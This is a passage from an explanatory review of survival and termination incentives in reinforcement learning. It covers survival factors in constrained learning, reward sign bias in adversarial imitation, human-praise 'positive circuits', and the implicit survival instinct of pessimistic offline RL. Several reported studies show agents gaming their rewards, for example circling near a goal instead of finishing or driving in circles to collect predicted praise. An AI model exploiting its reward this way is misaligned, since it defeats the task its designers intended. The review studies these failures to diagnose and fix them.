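Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such methods optimise and extended them to algorithms that learn from stored experience. They multiply the value of each action by a survival factor

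α = exp(−λ · cost)

where the cost adds up the sizes of all the violations at that step and λ sets how severely they count. An action within every limit has a cost of 0 and an α of 1. With λ = 0.2, a total violation of 1 gives an α of about 0.82, as if the step had an 18 percent chance of ending the episode.

Their version of termination is virtual. After a violation, the simulator doesn't reset and the robot keeps moving and gathering experience, but the learning rule reduces the reward for that step and everything after it. A robot that breaks some limit on nearly every step early in training therefore still has long episodes to learn from. The simulator can still end an episode in the ordinary way.

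Repeated violations greatly reduce an agent's return. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step forever at γ = 0.99, for a return of 100. A single violation of size 1 with λ = 0.2 reduces this to about 82. If the agent commits the same violation at every step, the return is α/(1 − γα), or about 4.3.

### The offset and what it buys

Milosevic and colleagues also add a constant η to the reward, so that the learning rule uses α · (r + η). To explain what the constant does, they pick a random step in the run, where step t has probability (1 − γ)γ^t, and ask how likely it is that no virtual ending has happened by then. Call this the survival probability. They prove that

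(1 − γ) · return with r + η = (1 − γ) · return with r + η · survival probability

where both returns include the survival factors. Adding a constant to every reward is therefore the same as rewarding the survival probability directly. An engineer who needs that probability to reach a certain level, say 90 percent, can raise η until it does. The constant is a survival bonus in the sense of the Hopper's +1, except that the agent has to stay within the limits to collect all of it.

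In their main experiment, the reward already contained such a constant. They trained three simulated humanoids, moved by 18, 22 and 90 muscles, with a reward of 1 minus the muscular effort. With this reward alone, the humanoids wouldn't learn to walk, because the best policy would be to relax every muscle. They learned to walk because of the limits, which included a minimum speed of 1.085 metres per second, a maximum force of 1.3 body weights on the ground, and caps on the torque at the joints. The speed violation is the shortfall as a fraction of the minimum, so a motionless humanoid has a violation of exactly 1. With their λ of 0.2, standing still for ever is worth at most the 4.3 calculated above, while walking with little effort is worth nearly 100. Unlike the standing robots in the earlier experiments, a humanoid that stands still can't collect its whole bonus.

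All three humanoids reached stable walking within about 5 to 10 million training steps, and the average violation fell close to zero. Milosevic and colleagues compared this approach with an existing method that keeps adjusting the penalty for effort during training. The best scores for how closely the gait matched recorded human walking were about equal, at 62.9 percent against 64.6 for the 90-muscle model. Training was much steadier with the survival factor. The 90-muscle model reached its best score after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the existing method, though Milosevic and colleagues warn against treating this difference as a measure of learning speed. They also searched extensively for limits that produced human-like walking, so the gait didn't result from the incentive alone.

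In a further test on the 22-muscle model, they dropped effort from the objective and trained one set of policies on survival alone. These policies were no more likely to survive than the ordinary ones (probability 0.683 versus 0.691), and they violated the limits by larger amounts. The constant in the ordinary reward seems to have provided about as much survival incentive as this training method could use.

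### Where the incentive fails to enforce a limit

Milosevic and colleagues also tested the method on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, where the total cost of an episode should stay below 25. Rewards in these tasks can be negative, so they set η to 0.1, enough to keep a mild penalty from making it attractive to end the episode. After a million training steps, the version they recommend met the cost limit in six of the eight tasks, compared with two for the same underlying algorithm without the survival factor.

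Their tests with a fixed λ show more about when the incentive takes hold. These tests used a second version of the method, in which a virtual ending also stops the algorithm's extra reward for varied behaviour. HalfCheetah is a running robot with a speed limit, and CarButton is a navigation task.

| λ | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | CarButton reward | CarButton cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
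| 0.005 | 8,797 | 975 | 11.3 | 232 |
| 0.05 | 2,918 | 2.2 | −0.1 | 77.4 |
| 0.1 | 2,868 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 2,817 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 143 |
| 0.5 | 2,766 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 137 |

At the lowest setting, the HalfCheetah ran fast and exceeded the limit. At every higher setting it stayed within the limit, and raising λ from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced its reward by only about 5 percent, so an engineer wouldn't need to tune this incentive finely. In CarButton, no setting produced a policy that both did the task and met the limit. The one policy that met the limit, at λ = 0.1, had zero reward and zero cost, much like the walker that balances without taking a step.

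The survival factor and the cost budget measure different things, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose a policy commits no violations in 90 percent of its runs and enormous ones from the start in the rest. Its survival probability is about 90 percent. If the bad runs become ten times worse, the average cost grows tenfold, but the survival probability stays about the same because those runs already contribute almost nothing to it. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the average cost can become arbitrarily large while the survival probability stays the same. They add that their method discourages violations but doesn't rule any out, so a robot that must never take a certain action needs a separate mechanism to block it.

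Within those bounds, the incentive is strong and fairly reliable. Simulated bodies with up to 90 muscles learned from it to stay within several physical limits at once, and the same method worked on a real four-legged robot.

### What ends up in the controller

Recent work on humanoid robots still uses survival bonuses. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained controllers for three humanoids, Unitree's G1 and two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas, to walk in a human style under joystick control. Training began with a teacher policy that followed recorded human movements in simulation. Its reward included terms for matching the recording and moving smoothly, plus a survival bonus to discourage premature termination. An episode ended early if the robot strayed too far from the recording.

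The next policy, the student, never received this reward while learning from the teacher. Zhang and colleagues trained it to reproduce the teacher's actions using only the robot's own sensor readings and the joystick command. It learned by imitation to stay upright on commands that were common in the recordings, but it fell on rare ones, such as moving sideways while turning. They then trained it further with a wider range of commands and a reward that again included the survival bonus, and it no longer fell in the same simulated tests. They didn't test the bonus separately, and the wider range of commands may explain much of the improvement.

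The finished controller is a single small neural network. Fifty times a second, it takes in the command and the robot's velocity, tilt, joint positions, joint speeds and last action, and outputs target positions for the joints. It doesn't receive the reward or the time left in an episode, and it doesn't need the part of the training system that estimated future reward to run. As with the pole, staying upright isn't evidence that the network represents its own survival, though nobody has shown that it doesn't.

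A controller can estimate how close it is to the end of an episode and use that estimate to choose its actions. Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a pole-balancing agent this way, with no estimate of reward. One network learned how dangerous each state was from how soon a failure had followed similar states. Others predicted the next state for each possible push, and the agent chose the push whose predicted state was least dangerous. It learned to balance the pole from fewer steps than the standard algorithms they compared it with.

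Designers can also write a self-preservation objective into the reward. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, simulated an agent that lives on a small grid and has to eat to keep its battery near a healthy level. The reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability that the agent survives that step. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability of surviving the whole run.

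The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so Yoshida's objective adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps instead of stopping when the agent dies. Over 1,000 steps, a 1 percent chance of dying at each step gives a total of about −10, and a 10 percent chance gives about −105. If the sum stopped at death, with no limit on the number of steps, the expected totals would be about −1.005 and −1.054, because the riskier agent would receive larger penalties for fewer steps. Ending the episode at death creates the survival incentive in the Hopper task, but it would remove nearly all of that incentive from Yoshida's reward, which is designed only for survival.

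## Survival incentives hidden in learned rewards

The designers of the Hopper wrote its reward themselves, so they knew it was positive. When a program instead learns the reward from demonstrations or human feedback, the reward's sign may depend on a formula chosen for unrelated reasons. The agent can then have an unintended survival or termination incentive.

### Turning a classifier's score into a reward

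Imitation learning uses recordings of an expert to train an agent to do a task the way the expert does. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It often fails when recordings are scarce, because small errors lead the agent into states that the expert never visited.

Adversarial imitation learning works better when there are few recordings. It trains a classifier, called the discriminator, alongside the agent. The discriminator takes in a single step (a state and the action chosen there) and outputs D, an estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert rather than the agent. A formula turns D into a reward, and the agent learns to collect more of it through ordinary reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, the discriminator keeps retraining on the agent's latest steps.

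Researchers have used two reward formulas with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known of these methods. The related method adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses a third. The table gives each reward for three values of D, using natural logarithms.

| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
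| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give a higher reward for a more expert-like step, but they differ in sign. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, which favours long episodes, and log D is never positive, which favours short ones. Kostrikov and colleagues trace log D to the original loss function of generative adversarial networks, which generate data such as images and have no episodes.

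AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training, because the discriminator easily tells an untrained agent from the expert and so outputs a low D. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that agents commonly respond by ending episodes early to avoid further penalties, instead of learning to imitate the expert.

### A detour that beats the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect of the positive reward in a task with three states. The agent starts in state 1 and can move only to state 2. From there it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to state 1. The expert goes straight to the goal, while the rival behaviour returns to state 1 once before going to the goal.

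Suppose the agent takes this detour in every episode. Half of its steps go from 1 to 2, a quarter go back, and a quarter go to the goal. The expert's steps are split equally between the first move and the last. Ignoring discounting, the ideal D for a step is the expert's frequency divided by the sum of the two frequencies. That gives 0.5 for moving from 1 to 2, 0 for going back, and 2/3 for moving to the goal. The rewards −log(1 − D) are then about 0.301, 0 and 0.477. (These are base-10 logarithms, as in the original example. A different base would multiply every reward by the same number.)

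Write r(s1) for the reward for the step from 1 to 2 and r(s2) for the reward for the step to the goal. The expert's return is r(s1) + γ·r(s2), while the detour returns r(s1) + γ²·r(s1) + γ³·r(s2). The expert's route therefore wins only if

r(s1) < r(s2) · (1 − γ²)/γ

At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is 0.0201·r(s2). The first reward would have to be about 2 percent of the second, but it is 63 percent. The expert's route returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06. If the rewards stayed the same, circling between the two states forever would return 15.1.

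Retraining the discriminator doesn't remove the problem. If the agent copied the expert perfectly, both of the expert's steps would have a D of 0.5 and earn the same reward. The step back can't earn less than 0, so one detour would still raise the return whenever γ is above about 0.618. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) derived the same threshold for an expert route of any length. Their agent follows the expert until one step before the goal, then alternates forever between expert and non-expert actions, earning a reward on every second step. Most algorithms use a discount factor well above 0.618, so an agent that maximises this reward has an incentive to stay near the goal without reaching it.

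This is the implicit survival bonus that Kostrikov and colleagues noticed. It exists no matter how accurately the discriminator classifies the steps. Unlike the Hopper's +1, the bonus varies with D and changes during training.

### High scores without an expert

If the bonus doesn't depend on what the discriminator has learned, an agent should benefit from it even when the discriminator has learned nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on the Hopper by fixing the discriminator's output, D, at 0.5 for every step, so the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did and had no information from the expert. The agent still scored around 1,000 on the Hopper's own reward, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved with real demonstrations.

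A hopper that stands still until the time limit also scores close to 1,000, so the survival incentive alone would produce roughly this result. An adversarial method that scores 1,000 on the Hopper therefore hasn't necessarily imitated anything. To show that it has, it has to score higher than a baseline run with D frozen at 0.5.

An incentive to end the episode can also look like successful imitation. Jena and colleagues trained agents to cross an empty room to a goal, where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode before the time limit. They froze the discriminator's output D at 0.5 and used the reward log D, so every step gave the same negative reward. The trained agents reached the goal in every test run, again with no information from an expert. Agents trained with the positive formula and the same frozen discriminator never reached it.

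### Letting the discriminator score the ending

Both biases come from the zero that the learning rule assigns after an episode ends. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore let the discriminator set that number too. Their algorithm adds one entry to the description of each state, which is 1 for the absorbing state and 0 for every other state. Whenever a run reaches a terminal state, the algorithm appends a step into the absorbing state and a step from that state to itself. It does this for the expert's runs as well as the agent's, and the discriminator scores the added steps like any others. If r_a is the resulting reward for the absorbing state, the return from the last ordinary step T is

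r(s_T, a_T) + γ·r_a + γ²·r_a + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γ·r_a/(1 − γ)

Kostrikov and colleagues tried calculating this sum directly with the formula on the right, but found this much less stable than estimating it with bootstrapped values.

The reward for ending an episode now depends on what the expert does. If the expert finishes its episodes while the agent wanders, the absorbing state appears mostly in the expert's data, so D for that state rises and finishing becomes more attractive. D drops if the agent keeps falling while the expert stays upright, because the absorbing state then appears mostly in the agent's data.

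In the three-state task, suppose the absorbing state has a D of 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.301 at every step, and the other rewards are unchanged. The expert's route, straight to the goal, now has the highest return, at about 30.3. Taking one detour returns 30.0, and circling forever still returns 15.1 because an agent that never finishes never collects the new reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table. In one task the arm had to reach a given block in as few steps as possible, and in another it had to push one block next to another. A person demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. Given 600 demonstrations and the reward −log(1 − D), the agent completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour when the reward after an episode ended was fixed at zero. When the reward for the absorbing state was learned instead, the agent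 learned quickly, even though the demonstrations were noisy. This is better evidence for the repair than the algorithm's lead over GAIL on standard walking tasks, because the algorithm also reuses old experience, which by itself reduces how much new experience an agent needs.

### Goals, wrong doors and lava

The fix sends every ending to the same absorbing state. If an episode can end in success or failure, the discriminator can distinguish the two only by the steps before the end. At γ = 0.99, the shared reward after the end has 99 times the weight of the last step, so it can easily obscure a difference in that step.

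Jena and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the task can end only at the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way. DistShift ends at either the goal or a patch of lava. Each agent learned from 1,000 short expert runs. The table gives the proportion of test runs that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

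| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D, with D frozen at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the positive reward, the agents almost never finished, so their episodes ran to the time limit. The frozen negative reward made them hurry to the closest ending. Jena and colleagues explain that in GoToDoor this is the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. A trained discriminator corrected most of this, so the termination incentive did much less damage here than the survival incentive.

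The learned absorbing-state reward did worst in GoToDoor, as expected from the argument about shared endings. But Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which may partly explain the low score. Their version discards old experience, and they suspect that learning the extra reward was unstable.

They recommend the formula in the last row, which they call a neutral reward. Their argument assumes a perfect discriminator that gives +R for an expert action and −R for any other. An agent that circles then loses reward with each wrong step and can't recover it, so neither circling nor ending early can earn more than following the expert. A real discriminator provides such rewards only if the agent has already learned to take some expert-like steps. The argument doesn't cover the early, mostly negative phase that Kostrikov and colleagues described.

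That phase may explain why *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) found the opposite. Wang compared eight reward formulas on simulated robots, using GAIL with five expert runs. The table shows results for four of the formulas on four robots, where a score of 1 roughly matches the expert.

| Reward | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
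| −log(1 − D) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| log D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| e^D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

In Hopper and Walker2D, the agent can fall and end the episode, and whether it learned anything depended on the reward formula. In HalfCheetah and Reacher, episodes have a fixed length that the agent can't change, and all four formulas did about equally well. This is what we would expect if the sign of the reward matters mainly by influencing when the agent ends the episode.

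The neutral reward, the best of those in the grid worlds, failed completely on the two robots that can fall. The agents probably learned to fall early, before they could earn positive rewards, although Wang didn't test this explanation. Making the reward always positive didn't guarantee success either. The reward e^D lies between 1 and about 2.7, so even the least expert-like step earns 1. Wang suspects that this high minimum, which resembles the oversized survival bonus that taught Walker2D to balance without stepping forward, harms early training.

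None of these formulas suits every task. A user who picks one because it did well on the Hopper is in effect telling the agent that surviving is good, but imitation learning should extract that kind of task knowledge from the demonstrations.

### A pair of tasks that exposes the bias

A benchmark made up of walking robots can't reveal a hidden survival incentive, because staying up is already part of the task. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) adapted the three-state example into two tasks with the same states and moves. The agent can keep alternating between two states until the run stops after ten steps, or it can leave early for a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the expert stays, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the expert leaves as soon as it can. The imitation learner receives only the expert's runs, not these rewards, and a method that really imitates should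 pass both tests.

Freire and colleagues ran three published implementations of GAIL, training each one 15 times. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than a random policy on EarlyTerm−. The third did well on EarlyTerm− and badly on EarlyTerm+. Anyone who tested them on only one task would have concluded that some of them imitate perfectly. Since all three implement the same algorithm, a reader can't tell from the name "GAIL" in a paper which incentive the agents had.

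A method that learned its reward from comparisons between pairs of clips performed erratically on both tasks, with results ranging from expert to random. Its clips all had the same length and every step in a task gives the same reward, so no clip was better than another. The comparisons also never included the ending of the episode. They therefore contained no information, and the learned reward kept its random initial values. Bewley and colleagues, whose comparisons also did not determine the sign of the reward, avoided the problem by setting the sign by hand. Anyone who trains a model to score single steps, including those who build step-by-step reward models for language models, must also decide how to set the sign.

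### Praise as a survival bonus

People can also supply the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone examined agents whose trainer watches them and presses one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). A program learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each state and action, and the agent uses the prediction as its reward.

Knox and Stone found that human trainers tend to give more reward than punishment. Of 46 people who had taught agents in earlier studies, either to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley, 45 gave more reward over the training session, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the trainers of eight Tetris agents that couldn't clear ten lines per game gave more reward than punishment.

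In a task that ends at a goal, this generosity creates a problem that Knox and Stone call positive circuits. Suppose an agent can walk in a circle and the trainer's feedback over one lap adds up to more than zero. Without discounting, circling for ever then yields more than any finite reward at the goal. With γ = 0.99 and an average of 0.5 per step, circling has a return of about 50. The trainer meant "keep going, you're on the right track", but the learning rule counts the praise as reward, which the agent stops receiving once it reaches the goal.

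Knox and Stone first tested this with the car, which has to rock back and forth to reach the top of a hill. They took 19 reward models that people had trained in an earlier study and used them to train agents at different discount factors, giving each agent 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each one was driving in circles. The failing agents generally collected more predicted praise than the successful ones, so they had learned to do well by the reward model's measure.

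The people in that study had trained an agent that considered only immediate reward (γ = 0), and they might have given different feedback to a more far-sighted one. In a second experiment, each agent therefore learned from feedback on its own behavior. Through a crowdsourcing website, 42 people taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person was randomly assigned an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after five visits to the goal or 300 steps. The success rate fell steadily as γ rose. Although each group had only seven to ten people, the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was far larger than chance would explain.

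When γ was 0.99 or 1, most trainers adapted by giving more punishment than reward. One trainer whose agent had γ = 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work. But at the end of training, 35 of the 42 reward models (83 percent) still contained a circuit with net positive reward, including half of the models from trainers who had mostly punished.

### Making the goal worth reaching

An agent with γ = 0 has no survival incentive, but its trainer has to teach it the right move in every square. An alternative is to make all feedback negative. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) rejected this because it assumes that every ending is a success and leaves the trainer no way to signal otherwise. They also considered giving a positive reward in the absorbing state, but didn't test it.

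Knox and Stone tested removing the end of the episode. When the robot reached the water, it went straight back to the start, and the learning rule kept counting reward across the jump, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise. They point out that this is equivalent to giving the absorbing state a reward worth as much as starting again. Kostrikov and colleagues later changed the absorbing state's reward too, but learned it from demonstrations.

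With 20 to 23 trainers per group, the decline at high discount factors largely disappeared. Agents at γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, but the differences among the groups with γ below 1 were small enough to be due to chance.

The far-sighted agents had also learned more about the task. Knox and Stone took the agents that had reached the goal five times and placed them in ten squares off the usual route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 found the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. An agent that has learned only which moves earn praise can't plan around an obstacle, because it hasn't learned where the goal is. Setting γ to 0 therefore removes the survival incentive, but it also makes the agent considerably less able to reach the goal when its usual route is blocked.

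Even without an ending, an agent can be slow to find the goal if it can't update all its value estimates often. In the 30-square grid, the agent could update its estimate for every square about 40 times per move. Larger tasks don't allow this, so Knox and Stone tried an agent that concentrated its updates on states near its current position. Without an ending, it needed a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for the agent that updated everything. They suspect that praise is again responsible. All value estimates started at zero, so squares where the agent had already collected praise looked better than unvisited squares, and it kept returning to them.

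## The survival instinct of offline reinforcement learning

In offline learning, each step in the recorded data is labeled with a reward. Researchers can change these labels, leave the rest of the data alone, and see what the agent learns. On many standard datasets, the agent does about as well as it does with the true rewards, even when the new labels have nothing to do with the task. Simulated robots trained on wrong rewards sometimes stay upright longer than robots trained on the true ones.

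This also happens when every reward is zero or negative, so it must have a cause other than the implicit survival bonus that positive learned rewards provide, although the two effects look similar.

### Rewards that barely mattered

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the puzzle while looking for datasets on which a good reward makes a difference. They took tasks from D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, and trained agents with the true rewards, with every reward replaced by the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero. The table shows some of the agents' returns under the true reward, averaged over three training runs. "Random", "medium" and "expert" describe the skill of the policy that produced the data.

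| Dataset | True rewards | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 |
| Medium-sized maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |
| Merging traffic | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 |

When all rewards were zero, the running HalfCheetah lost only about 5 percent of its return, while the maze agent lost about three quarters. The maze recordings show a ball travelling to randomly chosen places, so without rewards they don't indicate which place is the goal.

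Shin and colleagues attribute the good results on expert data to imitation. Their algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to better returns than expected. When all rewards are zero, no action gets extra weight and the algorithm becomes plain behavioural cloning, which is good enough if the data comes from an expert.

Training with the average reward beat training with zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. An ordinary survival incentive may explain this. The Hopper receives a reward of 1 for each healthy step, so its average reward is positive, and a positive constant gives more weight to actions that came early in long episodes. On HalfCheetah, whose episodes all have the same length, the average reward beat zero on only three of five datasets. This evidence is weak because each result comes from only three training runs.

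For *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many on deliberately wrong rewards. One dataset came from a policy that moved the Hopper at random, so it fell after 22.1 steps on average. After they negated every reward in this dataset, an agent trained on it with the ATAC algorithm stayed up for an average of 958.8 out of a possible 1,000 steps. Neither imitation nor positive rewards can explain this result.

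### How pessimism keeps an agent within its data

An offline learner can't test actions that are missing from its data, so its value estimates for those actions are guesses. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated. Many offline algorithms guard against this with pessimism, which means assigning low values to actions and states that the data don't cover.

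These low values spread backwards through the data. The value of an action includes the discounted value of the state it leads to, so even a recorded action gets a low value if it leads toward states where the recordings stop. A pessimistic learner avoids such states many steps in advance. Behavioural cloning doesn't do this, because it only copies the action recorded in the current state.

Suppose the data contain three options. The agent can continue forever through well-recorded states, follow a path whose recording stops after three steps, or follow a path that reaches a recorded terminal state after three steps. With γ = 0.99 and no reward below −1, ATAC's settings allow value estimates as low as −200, so suppose that whatever follows the point where the recording stops has that value. The terminal state has value 0, as usual.

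| Reward per step | Go on within the data | Recording stops | Recorded terminal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100 | −191.1 | 2.97 |
| 0 | 0 | −194.1 | 0 |
| −1 | −100 | −197.0 | −2.97 |

The path where the recording stops is the worst option in every row, whether rewards are positive or negative. As in online learning, the terminal state is worse than continuing when rewards are positive and better when they are negative. An offline agent can therefore have two reasons to keep going. The first requires positive rewards and a learning rule that assigns the ending a value of zero. The second comes from a gap in the data and applies with any reward, provided the learner is pessimistic enough.

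Li and colleagues describe the second reason as a hidden constraint. Let c(s, a) be 1 if the data don't cover action a in state s, and 0 if they do. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

maximise E[Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t · c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ 0

where r is whatever reward the labels give. Since c is never negative, the constraint requires the agent never to leave the data. Nobody writes this constraint into the algorithm.

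The proof relies on the fact that the data don't determine rewards outside their coverage, so many reward functions agree with the labels on every recorded step and differ elsewhere. A pessimistic algorithm has to find a policy that does nearly as well as possible under all of these functions, including those that give unrecorded actions rewards as low as some very low limit. One of them is r − λc, which subtracts a large penalty λ each time the agent leaves the data. A policy can do well under that function only if it rarely leaves. Li and colleagues show that ATAC, a related algorithm called PSPI and several others meet this requirement. Their list doesn't include two popular algorithms, CQL and IQL.

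"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" calls the resulting tendency a survival instinct. Survival here means staying within the recorded data, which may or may not coincide with a long episode.

### A key, some lava and four sets of rewards

A small grid world illustrates the mechanism. The agent has 20 steps to reach a key. Reaching it gives +1, touching lava gives −1, and every other move gives −0.01. After reaching the key, the agent stays there and receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. In 100 of the 500 runs in the dataset, the agent takes the best route to the key. In the other 400, it walks into the lava and the recording stops.

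Behavioural cloning copies the most common action in each state, so it walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. Li and colleagues compared it with PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm for small problems that keeps a separate value for every state and time step. PEVI reached the key with the highest possible return, 0.92, whether it was trained with the true rewards, zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards negated.

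PEVI also subtracts a penalty for rarely recorded actions, but the penalty is unnecessary here because the grid is fully predictable. With zero rewards, the run to the key fills all 20 steps and has a value of 0. The run into the lava reaches a state in which the data contain no further action. PEVI gives that state a value of −1, just below the lowest possible return, so the whole run has a value of −1. With negated rewards, touching the lava gives a reward of +1, but the lowest possible return is also lower, so the lava run still has a lower value than the run to the key.

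PEVI avoids the lava, even though no label marks it as bad, because the person who collected the data stopped recording there. As in the pole task, the rule for ending a run gives the agent information that is missing from the reward.

### When staying within the data is good behaviour

Pessimism explains why the agent stays within its data, but not why staying there helps with the task. In the grid world it helps because the longest runs are also the best, which Li and colleagues call a length bias. This bias arises whenever people stop a recording because something has gone wrong, such as when a robot falls or a safety driver intervenes. In the medium Hopper dataset, a run's score is almost proportional to its length.

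Length bias is one form of what the paper calls positive data bias. Consider all policies that stay within the data, or nearly so, and perform about as well as possible according to the reward labels. Let ε be the largest gap in true return between the best policy and any of these policies. The data then have a positive bias of 1/ε. If ε is 0, the bias is infinite, and all of these policies are as good as the best one.

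Data from the best policy have infinite bias whatever the reward labels, because a policy can stay within the data only by doing what the best policy did. The bias is also infinite if the labels differ from the true rewards only by potential-based shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Random behaviour can produce data with a positive bias, as it did for the Hopper, and skilled behaviour doesn't always do so. If an expert occasionally makes a terrible move, the data includes that move, and the hidden constraint then allows the agent to make it every time.

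The main theorem combines the two ingredients. Suppose the data cover everything that the best policy does, the bias is 1/ε, and the algorithm is pessimistic enough. Then, with high probability and some technical conditions,

true return of the best policy − true return of the learned policy ≤ ε + O(ι)

(1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(the agent has left the data by step t) ≤ ι

where ι shrinks toward zero as the data and the pessimism increase. The second line is the probability of having left the data by a randomly chosen step, with the same random step that Milosevic and colleagues used to define survival probability. Either correct rewards or a positive data bias is enough for a good policy, a property that Li and colleagues call double robustness. They point out that the theorem ignores how hard it may be to find a policy that stays within the data, so an actual training run can still fail.

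### The Hopper on wrong rewards

Li and colleagues tested five algorithms on recordings of three robots, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated true rewards. The table shows how long the Hopper stayed up after training on the random dataset, averaged over ten training runs. For every column except the first, they deleted the recorded falls from the training data. For comparison, the Hopper stayed up for 93.2 steps with behavioural cloning and 22.1 steps in the data.

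| Algorithm | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated | True rewards, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 79.3 | 714.2 | 552.7 | 958.8 | 567.2 |
| PSPI | 99.2 | 354.5 | 513.9 | 749.1 | 517.3 |
| IQL | 108.7 | 137.1 | 12.8 | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| CQL | 48.4 | 41.8 | 28.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Decision transformer | 245.2 | 239.7 | 103.2 | 295.1 | not tested |

ATAC and PSPI, for which Li and colleagues proved a survival instinct, lasted far longer with every wrong reward than with the true rewards and the falls left in. CQL lasted only 6.0 steps with negated rewards. An algorithm designed to be pessimistic can still fail to produce the effect if it isn't pessimistic enough or its training is too unstable. The decision transformer has no pessimism. It learns to predict which action goes with a requested return, yet it outlasted behavioural cloning with every label, so pessimism isn't the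 only way to last longer than the average recording.

The random labels are weak evidence for a separate mechanism because they average 0.5 per step and could act as a survival bonus. The zero and negated labels rule out this explanation.

With negated rewards on the random dataset, ATAC kept the Hopper up for 958.8 steps but scored 30.5 on D4RL's scale, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. That is about what a Hopper gets for standing still, and the random data contain few examples of anything better. On the medium dataset, where the recorded robot does hop, ATAC scored 91.5 with negated rewards and 84.8 with the true ones. In both cases, the survival instinct kept the robot within the data, so what it did depended on the behavior recorded there.

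The experiments make the wrong rewards look more useful than they would be in practice, because Li and colleagues used the true reward to choose each algorithm's settings. For each dataset and set of labels, they tried up to four settings, kept the one that scored best in the simulator by the true reward, and trained ten new agents with it. The true reward never entered the training data, but it influenced how pessimistic each algorithm was. An engineer who had only wrong labels couldn't have chosen the settings this way.

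### Data that leave the agent a choice

The theorem predicts that wrong rewards harm performance when an agent can stay within the data by behaving either well or badly. ATAC's scores on the same scale are consistent with this.

| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
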